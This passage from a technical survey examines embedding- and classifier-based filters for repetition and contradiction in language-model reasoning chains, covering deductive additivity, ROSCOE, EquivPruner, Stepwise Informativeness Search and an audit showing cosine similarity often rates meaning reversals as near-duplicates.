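In *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023) replaced the backward test with arithmetic on embeddings. An encoder has deductive additivity if the sum of two premises' embeddings is closer to the embedding of a conclusion that follows from them than to the embedding of a statement that doesn't. The new agreement test computes the cosine similarity between the sum and the conclusion's embedding, and rejects the conclusion if the score is too low. The program also drops a search branch if too many of its conclusions score poorly.

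A repetition filter does the reverse, rejecting a step that is too close to a single earlier one. For illustration, suppose that two premises have the embeddings (3, 4) and (5, 0), so their sum is (8, 4):

| Conclusion | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the sum | Highest cosine similarity to a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines both premises | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.89 |
| Copies the second premise | (5, 0) | 0.89 | 1 |
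| Changes the subject | (3, −4) | 0.18 | 0.60 |

An agreement test that rejects scores below 0.7 removes the step that changes the subject but keeps the one that copies an input. A repetition filter with a threshold of 0.9 does the opposite. This is why the program still needs a separate rule against exact duplicates of the inputs.

The two tests can also conflict. If two premises have embeddings of equal length and a cosine similarity of c, each premise has a similarity to their sum of

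√((1 + c) / 2)

This exceeds 0.9 once c is above 0.62. A conclusion that points exactly along the sum would then get a perfect score on the agreement test, but a repetition filter with a threshold of 0.9 would reject it.

Sprague and colleagues measured how well real encoders separate right premises from wrong ones. They compared each EntailmentBank conclusion with the sum of its own premises, with a sum in which one premise was random, and with a sum of two random premises. The average cosine similarities were:

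| Encoder | Both premises random | One premise random | Both premises correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3 embeddings | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

A threshold of 0.75 would suit SimCSE fairly well, but with GPT-3 embeddings it would accept the average random pair. Even with a better threshold, GPT-3 embeddings would leave little room to detect one wrong premise. Sprague and colleagues don't report the threshold they used, and they didn't evaluate the program without the agreement test.

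Premises can also be close to a conclusion in the embedding space without logically supporting it. "The store is closed" follows from "If it is Sunday, the store is closed" and "It is Sunday". When the researchers used GPT-3 embeddings to rank 16 pairs of premises by their similarity to this conclusion, the correct pair came tenth. The top pair had "I need to buy groceries" in place of "It is Sunday". An agreement test would therefore score the conclusion higher with the irrelevant premise than with the right one.

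The paper's main experiments used the same sums to choose which premises to combine. With the best encoders, the search proved 49% of the EntailmentBank goals, compared with 43% for a method based on shared words and 61% for SCSearch's trained scoring model. On *Everyday Norms*, all the encoders did slightly worse than the shared-word method.

### From proof search to free-form chains

Each step in these programs has two known premises, so a validator needs only a few comparisons. In a free-form chain, a step can depend on any of the accepted steps, so the filters have to compare it with all of them. The programs also have more options after a rejection, because the search can move on to another pair of premises if every conclusion from one pair fails. The two-filter loop must find an acceptable next step or use its fallback.

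The step models were small and trained specifically for sentence-length deductions. Current models make such simple inferences much more reliably, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The errors may still occur with newer models, because several of them result from what the tests measure.

Later systems kept parts of the design. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (Yang, Deng and Chen, 2022) trained a verifier whose examples of bad steps included copied premises, so that one score could penalize both repetition and poor logic. *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to general-purpose models. The model is prompted to derive a new statement from two premises without duplicating them, and prompted separately to judge whether the deduction is valid. Only statements that pass this check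 can support later steps.

On a set of logic problems, this method raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy to 73.0%, compared with 64.6% for an ordinary reasoning chain. Without the validity check, accuracy was 64.2%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the ban on duplicates separately, so their result supports checking the logic of each step but doesn't show whether filtering repetition helps.

Work on larger searches still removes duplicates but compares steps by meaning instead of exact wording. *Chopping Trees* (2025) merges similar steps before adding them to the search, and *ChainPrune* (2026) merges equivalent steps from different chains and reuses the best continuation. *Slim-SC* (2025) discards whole chains that resemble others, but it waits before comparing them because chains often begin by restating the problem and defining variables. Two chains can look nearly identical at first and still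 go on to solve the problem in different ways.

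## Scoring finished chains for repetition and contradiction

The two signals in the filters can also be used to score a finished chain. In December 2022, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta AI published *ROSCOE*, a set of 18 automatic scores for reasoning chains. One score uses embeddings to measure repetition, and another uses an NLI classifier to measure contradiction between steps. Experts also marked the errors in 965 chains, so the scores can be compared with human judgement.

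### Nine types of error

Golovneva and colleagues read reasoning chains from large models of the time and sorted the errors in them into nine types. The examples below are invented and use the earlier bakery problem.

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or unnatural language | "Rolls is 120 the bakery have." |
| Factuality | A detail conflicts with the problem | "The bakery sells 60 rolls in the morning." |
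| Hallucination | Information is absent from the problem, and irrelevant or wrong | "The baker burned 10 rolls." |
| Redundancy | A true statement is not needed for the answer | "Each tray holds two dozen rolls." |
| Repetition | A step restates an earlier one | "So the bakery has 120 rolls in all." |
| Missing step | The chain omits something the answer needs | Packing 50 rolls into bags without subtracting the afternoon sales |
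| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or don't fit together | "50 rolls are left at noon", then "40 rolls are left at noon" |
| Commonsense | The model lacks general knowledge | "A dozen rolls is 10 rolls." |
| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | "Half of 50 is 20." |

A repetition filter targets repetition and may catch some redundancy. A contradiction check targets coherency and factuality errors. Neither targets the other five error types, although the contradiction check may catch a wrong calculation if it conflicts with an earlier step.

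### The two formulas

Let C be the highest cosine similarity between any step and an earlier one, and let P be the highest contradiction probability over the same pairs. The two scores are

Repetition-Step = (1 − C) / 2

Self-Consistency = 1 − P

Higher is better for both scores. If the bakery chain had kept its repeated step, which had a similarity of 0.95, its Repetition-Step score would be at most 0.025. A related score, Source-Consistency, compares each step with each sentence of the problem.

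These scores correspond exactly to the filters' thresholds. A repetition filter with a threshold of 0.9 would accept every step of a chain if the chain's Repetition-Step score were at least 0.05. A contradiction filter with a threshold of 0.8 would require a Self-Consistency score of at least 0.2.

Golovneva and colleagues take the maximum because a contradiction anywhere in a chain signals that the whole argument has failed. This is reasonable if the classifier is always right, but otherwise one false alarm determines the entire chain's score, however sound the other steps are. A six-step chain has 15 pairs of steps and a 30-step chain has 435. At the 1% false-alarm rate used earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% for the short chain and 98.7% for the long one.

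Taking the maximum also penalizes longer chains. Adding a step can lower either score or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so a chain can score higher simply because it has fewer steps.

### Tests on artificially corrupted chains

Golovneva and colleagues took correct, mostly human-written chains from six datasets and corrupted half of them. The changes included copying a step, deleting one, negating one, changing a number, and inserting a step from another problem. One dataset has only single-step solutions, which leaves five for testing comparisons between steps.

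They measured success with Somers' D. For one corrupted and one intact chain picked at random, D is the chance that the intact chain has the higher score minus the chance that the corrupted one does. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0 means none, and a negative value means corrupted chains tend to score higher. D equals 2 × ROC-AUC − 1, so a D of 0.5 corresponds to an ROC-AUC of 0.75.

The table compares the two scores with the best of 11 existing measures of text quality, most of which compare the whole chain with the problem. The Repetition-Step results use an off-the-shelf encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder on reasoning chains barely changed this score on average.

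| Dataset | Copied step: Repetition-Step | Copied step: best existing measure | Negated step: Self-Consistency | Negated step: best existing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQASC (everyday science) | 1.00 | 0.37 | about 0.8 | 0.20 |
| EntailmentBank (science proofs) | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
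| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The high values for copied steps are unsurprising, because an exact copy has a cosine similarity of 1 and so always gets the worst possible score from Repetition-Step. Values fall below 1.00 only when intact chains contain steps that are nearly identical to each other. One correct ProofWriter proof uses the rule "If something is round then it eats the cow" twice, once for a squirrel and once for the cow. A repetition filter would reject the second use, even though it is necessary for the proof.

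Self-Consistency worked well on science explanations but hardly at all on mathematics and logic puzzles. When the corruption replaced one number at random, D was only 0.15 on MATH and 0.23 on AQuA. The classifier dates from 2022, so a newer one may do better, but some false calculations, like the halving mistake in the bakery chain, contradict no other step.

Deleting a step can improve a chain's score by making the chain shorter. On EQASC, whose explanations typically have two steps, D for this deletion was −1.00 for Repetition-Step and −0.71 for Self-Consistency. The incomplete chains scored better because they had no pair of steps left to compare.

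Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. For a score that compares the whole chain with the problem, a threshold of about 0.95 separated EntailmentBank chains with copied steps from intact ones. On EQASC, the same threshold would have flagged almost every chain, including the intact ones.

### Agreement with human judges

For a more realistic test, Golovneva and colleagues collected model-written chains for five datasets. Most came from GPT-3, and the chains for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, came from earlier published work. Five experts rated each chain's overall quality and marked the errors in every step. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, who labeled the chains inaccurately even when paid more than $30 an hour.

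The experts found a repeated step in only 10 of the 965 chains, so correlations with that label mean very little. On GSM8K, for example, Self-Consistency doesn't measure repetition but has a D of 0.98 for it, because both chains with repeated steps happened to score low. The closest label to repetition with enough cases is redundancy, which has between 13 and 25 per dataset. For contradiction, the closest label is logic errors, which also includes conclusions without enough support.

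| Dataset | Redundancy: Repetition-Step | Redundancy: strongest existing measure | Logic errors: Self-Consistency | Logic errors: strongest existing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 0.80 | −0.84 | 0.19 | −0.23 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.64 | −0.46 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| eSNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.48 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 0.66 | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.26 |
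| SemEval (everyday stories) | 0.54 | −0.52 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Repetition-Step tracked redundancy fairly well on all five datasets. The existing measures gave redundant chains higher scores, probably because many of those chains copy text from the problem. If these scores were reversed, the strongest existing measures would slightly outperform Repetition-Step on DROP and CosmosQA. That comparison favors the existing measures, because it chooses the best of 11 and reverses it afterwards, but the result suggests that much of this redundancy was easy to detect.

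Self-Consistency did much worse at its own task. A D of 0.19 means it ranks a random pair of chains correctly about 60% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. It was clearly useful only on eSNLI. On the other four datasets, its D was higher for redundancy (up to 0.58, on DROP) than for logic errors, likely because redundant chains tend to have more steps and therefore more chances of a high contradiction probability.

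A correct solution to one GSM8K problem shows how false alarms arise. Mary has 2 potted plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more and gives away one from each ledge. The model calculated 80 plants, then 98, then 40 given away and 58 remaining. Repetition-Step gave this chain 0.001, about as low as the chains with real repetition. That score implies that two of the steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.998, so a filter with any similarity threshold below that would have rejected a step the solution needed. The exact score depends on the fine-tuned encoder, but the cause is common in arithmetic, where successive steps use the same words with different numbers.

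### Did the scores predict wrong answers?

Golovneva and colleagues did not report how the scores relate to the correctness of final answers. The nearest measure is the experts' rating of overall quality, which ran from 1 for "incomprehensible and wrong" to 5 for "clear and correct". On GSM8K, D was 0.32 for Repetition-Step and 0.28 for Self-Consistency. On the other four datasets, D was between −0.03 and 0.16 for both scores.

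Even the GSM8K result may not reflect anything specific to repetition or contradiction. A score for how predictable a small language model found the text had a D of −0.33, so it was just as informative with its sign reversed. The experts also marked only 27 chains as containing hallucination, too few to settle whether either score predicts it.

### Repetition in the long chains of reasoning models

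Repetition has become much more common since those tests. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write long chains before they answer. One of them, Qwen3-8B, averaged 145 steps per mathematics problem. The researchers labelled 4,355 of its steps on a high-school mathematics competition and classed 49% as repetitive, 24% as irrelevant and 27% as informative.

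Fang and colleagues aimed to detect wrong final answers, which they call hallucinations. A detector uses the model's internal activations or its confidence to estimate whether an answer is wrong. They found that repetitive and irrelevant steps both made wrong answers harder to detect, and that removing those steps improved detection.

Raw embeddings were not enough to find these steps. Irrelevant steps often lay far from the rest, so a simple distance measure could identify some of them, but it couldn't separate repetitive steps from the informative ones close to them. This overlap is also a problem for a repetition filter, which detects close pairs rather than isolated steps. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can show that two steps are alike but not which one is worth keeping.

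Fang and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to rearrange the embeddings. It learns from attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one:

1. For each finished chain, add up the attention that the last token of the answer gives to each step. Informative steps received about twice as much on average as repetitive ones, and three times as much as irrelevant ones.
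2. Take the steps with the most attention as examples of informative steps, and those with the least as examples of noise.
3. Train the network to give every step a new embedding. Informative steps should end up close together, while noisy steps should end up far from them and from each other.
4. On a new chain, compute the new embeddings and remove the steps that are farthest from their neighbours. This stage doesn't need the attention scores.

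The training objective combines three average cosine similarities. Let I be the average between pairs of informative steps, N between pairs of noisy steps, and M between an informative and a noisy step. The network minimizes

L = (1 − I) + aN + bM

where a and b are weights. The term for N prevents noisy steps from forming a cluster of their own, in which they would have close neighbours and survive the filter. Without it, ROC-AUC on one dataset fell from 86.4% to 80.1%, slightly below the result with no filtering.

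The table gives the ROC-AUC for Qwen3-8B before and after filtering, as a percentage.

| Detector | TruthfulQA (factual questions) | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labelled activations | 80.4 → 86.4 | 81.1 → 87.1 |
| Classifier trained without labels | 68.6 → 87.3 | 63.3 → 81.3 |
| Predictability of the answer's tokens | 58.2 → 63.5 | 65.2 → 71.0 |
| The model's stated certainty | 50.4 → 61.1 | 57.2 → 65.1 |

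Filtering helped in all 32 combinations of detector, dataset and model in the main comparison. Removing steps at random made all four detectors worse on TruthfulQA, so the choice of steps mattered. Filtering directly by attention did worse than filtering with the trained network. But the network removes repetitive and irrelevant steps together, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from removing repetition.

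Fang and colleagues grouped similar steps and kept either the earliest or the latest from each group. Keeping the latest preserved more of the information behind the answer and led to better detection, possibly because a model first tries out an idea and later states it more completely. A live repetition filter keeps the early version and rejects the later one, so this result is a reason to doubt that the first version is usually the one to keep. However, the experiment used one model and one set of problems, and later steps may matter more partly because they are closer to the answer.

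### Keeping the steps that several chains share

Other recent work uses similarity the opposite way, to reject steps that are too unusual. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models reason badly because they are unsure of the answer. They gave four models the correct answer, asked for the reasoning, and scored it with parts of *ROSCOE*. The scores didn't improve consistently. On GSM8K, the average score for how closely the steps matched the problem stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for every model, with or without the answer.

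Ling and colleagues conclude that the flaws lie in the structure of the reasoning. The scores may also simply be insensitive, since they mostly measure similarity to the problem. The test left out Repetition-Step and Self-Consistency, so it provides no evidence about either.

CRAFT samples five chains for the same problem and finds the words that recur across their steps. It removes steps that share unusually few of those words, then has a language model turn each chain into a graph of steps and the logical links between them. CRAFT averages the strength of each link over all five chains and drops links below 0.3. A link that appears in only one chain averages at most 0.2, so it is always dropped. The model then writes a new chain that follows the combined graph.

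CRAFT had the highest accuracy in seven of eight settings. On one set of olympiad-level problems, it raised GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy from 33.7% with an ordinary chain to about 55%. Agreement between chains explains only part of this gain, because a version that started from a single chain still reached 48.8%. Replacing word overlap with cosine similarity between embeddings changed accuracy by between −3.8 and +1.2 points, and neither measure was consistently better. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the chains make the same mistake, the method can reinforce it.

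They also scored the new chains with *ROSCOE*, including an NLI test of whether any step contradicts the problem. The new chains did better than ordinary ones in all eight settings, but they averaged about 7 or 8 steps, compared with 13 to 40 for the ordinary chains. A shorter chain has fewer steps that could contradict the problem, so some of the improvement may come from length alone.

### From finished chains to live filtering

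A correlation on finished chains shows whether a score tends to rank faulty chains below sound ones. A live filter must accept or reject each step, and when faults are rare, most of its rejections can be wrong even if the score ranks chains well. On GSM8K, the experts marked 13 of 200 chains as redundant. Suppose a threshold flagged 70% of those and 20% of the others, roughly consistent with the D of 0.64. It would flag about 9 redundant chains and 37 that were not, so four out of five flags would be wrong.

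The correlation also can't show what the model would have written if a filter had rejected a repeated step, because every chain in these datasets continued from the step that the filter would have removed. The model might have made progress, restated the step in different words, or written something new and false.

Poor results on finished chains apply more readily to live filtering than good ones, because a live filter makes the same comparisons with the same encoder or classifier but can't use later steps. If Self-Consistency barely separates sound chains from illogical ones, a contradiction check that uses the same classifier will probably be poor at choosing which steps to reject. Regenerating the rejected steps is unlikely to make up for this, since Xiong and colleagues found no consistent benefit from rejecting steps at random.

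Good results, such as the link between Repetition-Step and redundancy, show only that the signal is worth trying. Testing whether it improves answers requires a program that rejects steps while the model is still working on the problem. Golovneva and colleagues left that use of their scores to future work.

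## Rejecting repeated steps during search

Two systems remove repetition while the model is still solving the problem. Stepwise Informativeness Search compares each new step with earlier steps of the same chain, as a repetition filter does. EquivPruner compares several candidates for the same next step and drops duplicates. Both sample several candidates at once and continue with the ones that remain, so neither regenerates a rejected step. Both saved tokens and usually raised accuracy slightly, but their experiments didn't measure how many steps were false.

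### Comparing conclusions instead of whole steps

*Stepwise Informativeness Search for Improving LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zhao and Ren, 2025) starts from beam search, which extends several reasoning chains in parallel. The search samples two possible next steps for each of three chains, then keeps the best three of the six resulting chains, normally those the model gives the highest probability.

The novelty rule changes this ranking. It extracts each step's conclusion by splitting the sentence at commas and at words such as "so" and "thus". It then compares conclusions by their trigrams, which are runs of three words. If Sim(cₜ, cⱼ) is the similarity between the new conclusion and that of an earlier step j, the novelty of step t is

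Nₜ = 1 − max Sim(cₜ, cⱼ), taken over all earlier steps j

A candidate whose novelty is at or below a threshold scores −100, which in effect excludes it. The threshold is 0.5 for logic problems and 0.4 for exam questions. If all six candidates are repeats, the search still has to keep three of them. The rule mainly applies after the third step, and it exempts the final answer, which often restates the last step.

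Comparing conclusions avoids a mistake that whole-step comparison can make. The ProofWriter proof mentioned earlier needs the rule "If something is round then it eats the cow" twice. A model might write:

- "Because the squirrel is round, and if something is round then it eats the cow, so the squirrel eats the cow."
- "Because the cow is round, and if something is round then it eats the cow, so the cow eats the cow."

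Suppose similarity is the number of shared trigrams divided by the number of distinct trigrams across both texts. The two full steps share 12 of 24 trigrams, so the second step has a novelty of 0.5 and the rule would reject it. The conclusions alone share one of five trigrams, "eats the cow", so comparing only those gives a novelty of 0.8 and the rule would keep the step.

Comparing whole steps can also miss a repetition if the premises differ enough, as they do in a family puzzle that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration. The fifth step concludes that Beatrice is Dan's cousin, and a candidate for the seventh step reaches the same conclusion through other relatives. A verifier that only checks logic would accept the candidate because it is valid.

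Comparing trigrams, like counting shared words, is quick but misses many paraphrases. Wang and colleagues consider this partly useful because it lets a model check a result in different words.

### Favouring neglected steps

The second rule addresses models' tendency to overlook the middle of a long text. It looks for earlier conclusions that the chain has not yet used. A conclusion counts as neglected if its trigram similarity to every later step is below 0.3. The most recent step always counts because no step follows it.

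For each candidate, the program measures how much attention its tokens give to the neglected steps. It averages the highest attention values, multiplies the average by 2 and adds the result to the chain's log probability. Because only the highest values count, a candidate can score well by using only one of the neglected steps.

This rule alone could reward a candidate that merely restates a neglected step, since it would probably attend heavily to that step. The novelty rule guards against this.

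On family puzzles that need eight steps, Llama-3-8B answered 57.9% correctly when every step built on at least one neglected step, and 22.4% otherwise. This is only a correlation, since skill at a puzzle may lead a model both to use its earlier results and to answer correctly.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prompt that tells the model to begin each step by naming its sources, as in "From Step-1 and Query". They call this self-grounding.

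### How much the novelty rule contributed

The main tests used two small Llama models on four datasets. FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems, MMLU-Pro has exam questions from 14 fields, and GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions. Across the four datasets, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 32.3% with an ordinary chain, 36.7% with a vote among six chains, and 41.0% with both rules and the self-grounding prompt. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3%, 47.2% and 49.5% in the same three conditions.

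The smaller model's results on two datasets isolate the novelty rule:

| Method | FOLIO (204 problems) | MMLU-Pro (280 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 41.2% | 30.4% |
| Beam search with the novelty rule | 45.1% | 32.1% |
| Beam search with the neglected-step rule | 42.6% | 32.5% |
| Beam search with both rules | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Beam search with self-grounding | 50.5% | 32.9% |
| Beam search with both rules and self-grounding | 52.0% | 33.9% |

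With the novelty rule alone, the model solved eight more problems on FOLIO and five more on MMLU-Pro. Chance could explain much of these small gains. On FOLIO, the prompt helped more than the filter. When the model was already naming its sources, adding both rules helped it solve only three more problems on each dataset.

Replacing trigrams with a small sentence encoder made little difference. With both rules and self-grounding, the smaller model solved one fewer problem on FOLIO and three more on MMLU-Pro. This modestly supports using embeddings in a repetition filter, at least when the filter compares conclusions.

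The reduction in tokens is clearer. On FOLIO, the two rules cut the tokens used by the search from about 2,400 to 1,890, or 21%, and reduced running time from 123 to 103 minutes. Two search methods in which a model judges each step used 46,300 and 75,000 tokens. The chains also contained fewer repeated conclusions, although Wang and colleagues counted repeats by trigram overlap, which is similar to how the filter detects them.

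The largest reduction in chain length came from a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its final chains on FOLIO shrank from an average of 1,105 tokens to 588, and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 70.1%. These changes are hard to attribute to the novelty rule, because the search kept three chains and sampled one continuation for each, which, by the paper's description, left no spare candidate to discard. Choosing the final chain by total probability could explain some of the shortening, because every extra token lowers that probability. The comparison also doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the baseline was a single ordinary chain, not beam search.

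### Steps that look alike and steps that are equivalent

In *EquivPruner*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and returns most often to the promising ones. At each branching point, the model samples up to 10 candidates for the next step and a verifier scores them. If two candidates are the same step in different words, the search can waste tokens continuing both, so EquivPruner keeps only one. Because it compares only candidates for the same position, it can't stop a chain from repeating an earlier step.

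Such duplicates are common. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, sampled continuations from partly written solutions to grade-school problems. Most continuations of the same solution had a cosine similarity above 0.95. Regenerating a rejected step may therefore produce nearly the same step again.

Liu and colleagues argue that neither edit distance nor general embeddings can reliably find equivalent steps. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one text into the other. The Levenshtein ratio turns this into a score, which in one common version is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. Suppose the equation is 2x + 1 = 7 and the first candidate is "Subtract 1 from both sides to get 2x = 6."

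| Second candidate | Levenshtein ratio to the first | Equivalent to the first? |
|---|---|---|
| "Subtract 1 from both sides to get 2x = 8." | 1 − 1/41 = 0.98 | No |
| "Taking 1 away from each side leaves 2x = 6." | about 0.5 | Yes |

The steps in the first pair differ by one character out of 41, but 2x = 6 gives the correct solution, x = 3, while 2x = 8 gives x = 4. The steps in the second pair describe the same operation and result in different words. A filter that merges candidates with a ratio above 0.95 wrongly merges the first pair, possibly discarding the correct step, and wrongly keeps both steps of the second.

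Embeddings would probably recognize that the second pair is similar, but they may rate the first pair as even closer. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, had found that a general encoder was often insensitive to numbers. They asked people to judge whether two steps were the same, for 200 pairs from each of two datasets, and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the judgements:

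| Method | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| General encoder | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Encoder trained on pairs of steps | 0.88 | 0.66 |

Their training tested equivalence indirectly, counting two steps as the same if swapping one for the other barely changed the probability of what the model wrote next.

Newer encoders still often fail to recognize mathematical equivalence. Ye, Rao and colleagues (2026) collected 270 pairs of equivalent statements written in the vocabularies of different mathematical fields for *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?*. The best existing encoder ranked the matching statement first only 25% of the time, because it tended to group statements by terminology. These pairs are harder to match than two versions of an algebra step, so the result is a poor guide to how often a filter would fail on an ordinary reasoning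 chain.

### Training a model to recognize equivalence

Liu and colleagues count two steps as equivalent only if they express the same mathematical idea with the same logical structure, notation and method. For example, a wave runs between −1 and 3, with its midline at 1. One step calculates the amplitude as 3 − 1 = 2, and another as half of 3 − (−1), which is also 2. These steps aren't equivalent because their methods differ. This definition prevents different approaches from being merged just because they produce the same number.

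They trained the equivalence model in four stages:

1. A Qwen model sampled candidate steps for 7,500 competition problems. The researchers kept pairs with a Levenshtein ratio between 0.75 and 0.99.
2. GPT-4o rated 100,000 of these pairs from 0 (not equivalent) to 4 (exactly equivalent). A simple yes-or-no label had given inconsistent results. The researchers corrected its instructions until its labels agreed with human ones on 100 new pairs.
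3. They fine-tuned Longformer, a small language model, on 80,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for validation and testing.
4. During training, they repeatedly removed pairs of sentences that the model was confident were equivalent, then trained it on what was left. Two different steps often share a sentence, and removing it directs the training to the part that differs.

Of the test pairs that the model classed as equivalent, 85% were equivalent according to GPT-4o's labels, and the model found 87% of all equivalent pairs. On harder competition problems, with labels from GPT-5.1, these figures were 91% and 68%. The model was therefore less likely to merge different steps there but missed more duplicates.

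EquivPruner still relies partly on surface similarity. To save time, it treats two candidates as different if their Levenshtein ratio is 0.75 or lower, without running the trained model. The model would therefore never compare "Taking 1 away from each side leaves 2x = 6" with the first candidate. This makes EquivPruner better at separating steps that look alike than at finding equivalent steps that look different. Missing a duplicate wastes tokens, but wrongly merging two steps can remove the only correct candidate.

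### Accuracy and token savings

The table compares Monte Carlo tree search without and with EquivPruner. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and GSM8K's test set has 1,319 grade-school problems.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 83.4% → 84.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 96.4% → 96.6% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 36.6% → 37.4% | 22% |
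| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 83.8% → 85.1% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 75.6% → 75.6% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 91.1% → 90.8% | 40% |

The search consistently used far fewer tokens, while most changes in accuracy were tiny. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained three correct answers on MATH-500 and two on GSM8K. The safest conclusion is that accuracy stayed about the same.

A second kind of search, step-level beam search, is a more direct test of whether variety itself improves answers. It always keeps a fixed number of candidates, so removing a duplicate makes room for a different idea but saves few tokens. With EquivPruner, this search solved one more problem on each of three datasets.

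Liu and colleagues also tried other ways to detect duplicates on MATH-500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: tokens | Mistral-7B: accuracy | Mistral-7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 83.4% | 106,773 | 36.6% | 49,251 |
| SBERT, a general encoder | 82.6% | 70,142 | 33.0% | 30,876 |
| MathBERT, trained on mathematical text | 83.8% | 76,936 | not reported | not reported |
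| Levenshtein ratio above 0.95 | 83.0% | 105,118 | 35.5% | 46,608 |
| EquivPruner | 84.0% | 74,194 | 37.4% | 38,265 |

The best evidence against general embeddings is that Mistral answered 18 fewer problems correctly with SBERT. The evidence against all embeddings is weaker, because with Qwen, MathBERT came within one problem of EquivPruner's accuracy and saved almost as many tokens.

Results from other searches are also mixed. *Chopping Trees* uses a general encoder to merge candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.75. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it took less than half the time of the search it builds on, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 80.9% to 75.5%. On MATH-500, the same model lost only 0.4 points. In experiments by Wang, Song and colleagues, merging with a general encoder cut tokens by 57% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 82.7% compared with 82.4%. Their trained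 encoder cut tokens by 64% and reached 83.6%. General embeddings can therefore save tokens with little loss of accuracy in some searches, but the gain depends on the model, the problems and the threshold.

### Less repetition does not mean fewer false steps

The results show that search programs can remove much repetition without losing many correct answers. They provide little evidence about hallucination, because the researchers measured only final answers, tokens and duplicates. A chain can reach the right answer despite a false step, especially on FOLIO, where the only possible answers are true, false and uncertain.

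EquivPruner doesn't compare steps with the truth. If several candidates make the same mistake in the same way, it keeps one copy of the mistake. The effect on the remaining candidates depends on which steps the model repeats:

| Ten candidates before pruning | Candidates after pruning | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Seven versions of one correct step, three different mistakes | One correct, three false | 70% → 25% |
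| Three different correct steps, seven versions of one mistake | Three correct, one false | 30% → 75% |

This invented example assumes perfect duplicate detection. Pruning discards how often the model generated each step, including the one it generated seven times out of ten, so the verifier has to identify the correct candidate by its content. Pruning helps if the model keeps making the same mistake, but it can hurt if the model is usually right and the verifier is poor.

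The novelty rule could reduce hallucination indirectly. In one version of the family puzzle, the model repeats that Beatrice is Dan's cousin and then states that Orville is Don's father, which the puzzle doesn't say. Rejecting the repeated step might have changed the steps that followed. But the false claim about Orville is new, so the rule would accept it. Wang and colleagues didn't test how often rejecting a repeat prevents a false step.

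A filter that rejects repeated steps could also cause hallucinated ones. A model that has already solved the problem may have nothing useful left to add, and a filter that excludes every restatement then favours candidates that make new claims, whether or not they are true. *ChainPrune* uses a language model to give each step a single label from a set that includes "faulty" and "redundant". Labelling steps this way with and without the filter could show whether removing redundant steps leads to fewer or more faulty ones.

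A program can also treat repetition as a sign that the model has finished. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder to recognize steps that add nothing new. When the encoder flags a step, their program asks the model for a trial answer. The program normally stops the chain only if the model is confident and gives the same answer at the next flagged step. Across five reasoning models, this reduced token use by an average of 26% without lowering overall accuracy.

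## An audit of cosine-similarity thresholds

A repetition filter rejects steps that are very similar to earlier ones on the assumption that they add nothing, but a step can also be similar to an earlier one because it retracts it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested whether cosine similarity distinguishes restatements from reversals. The audit covers programs that compare two texts against a fixed threshold, such as filters that remove duplicate documents and guards that check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Their scores mostly tracked how much of the wording had changed. If that also holds for reasoning steps, a repetition filter will reject some of the most needed corrections.

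### Reversals keep most of the words

A writer usually reverses a sentence's meaning by adding or swapping a word, but replaces nearly every word when restating it faithfully in fresh language. Frias measured this difference with the same word-overlap ratio that Hong and colleagues used to filter solutions. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original sentence, and full restatements about 0.06.

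An encoder that responds strongly to wording will place a reversal that keeps most of the original's words closer to the original than a restatement in different words. In one of the audit's pairs, the original was "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness". The altered version began with "Administer" instead, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

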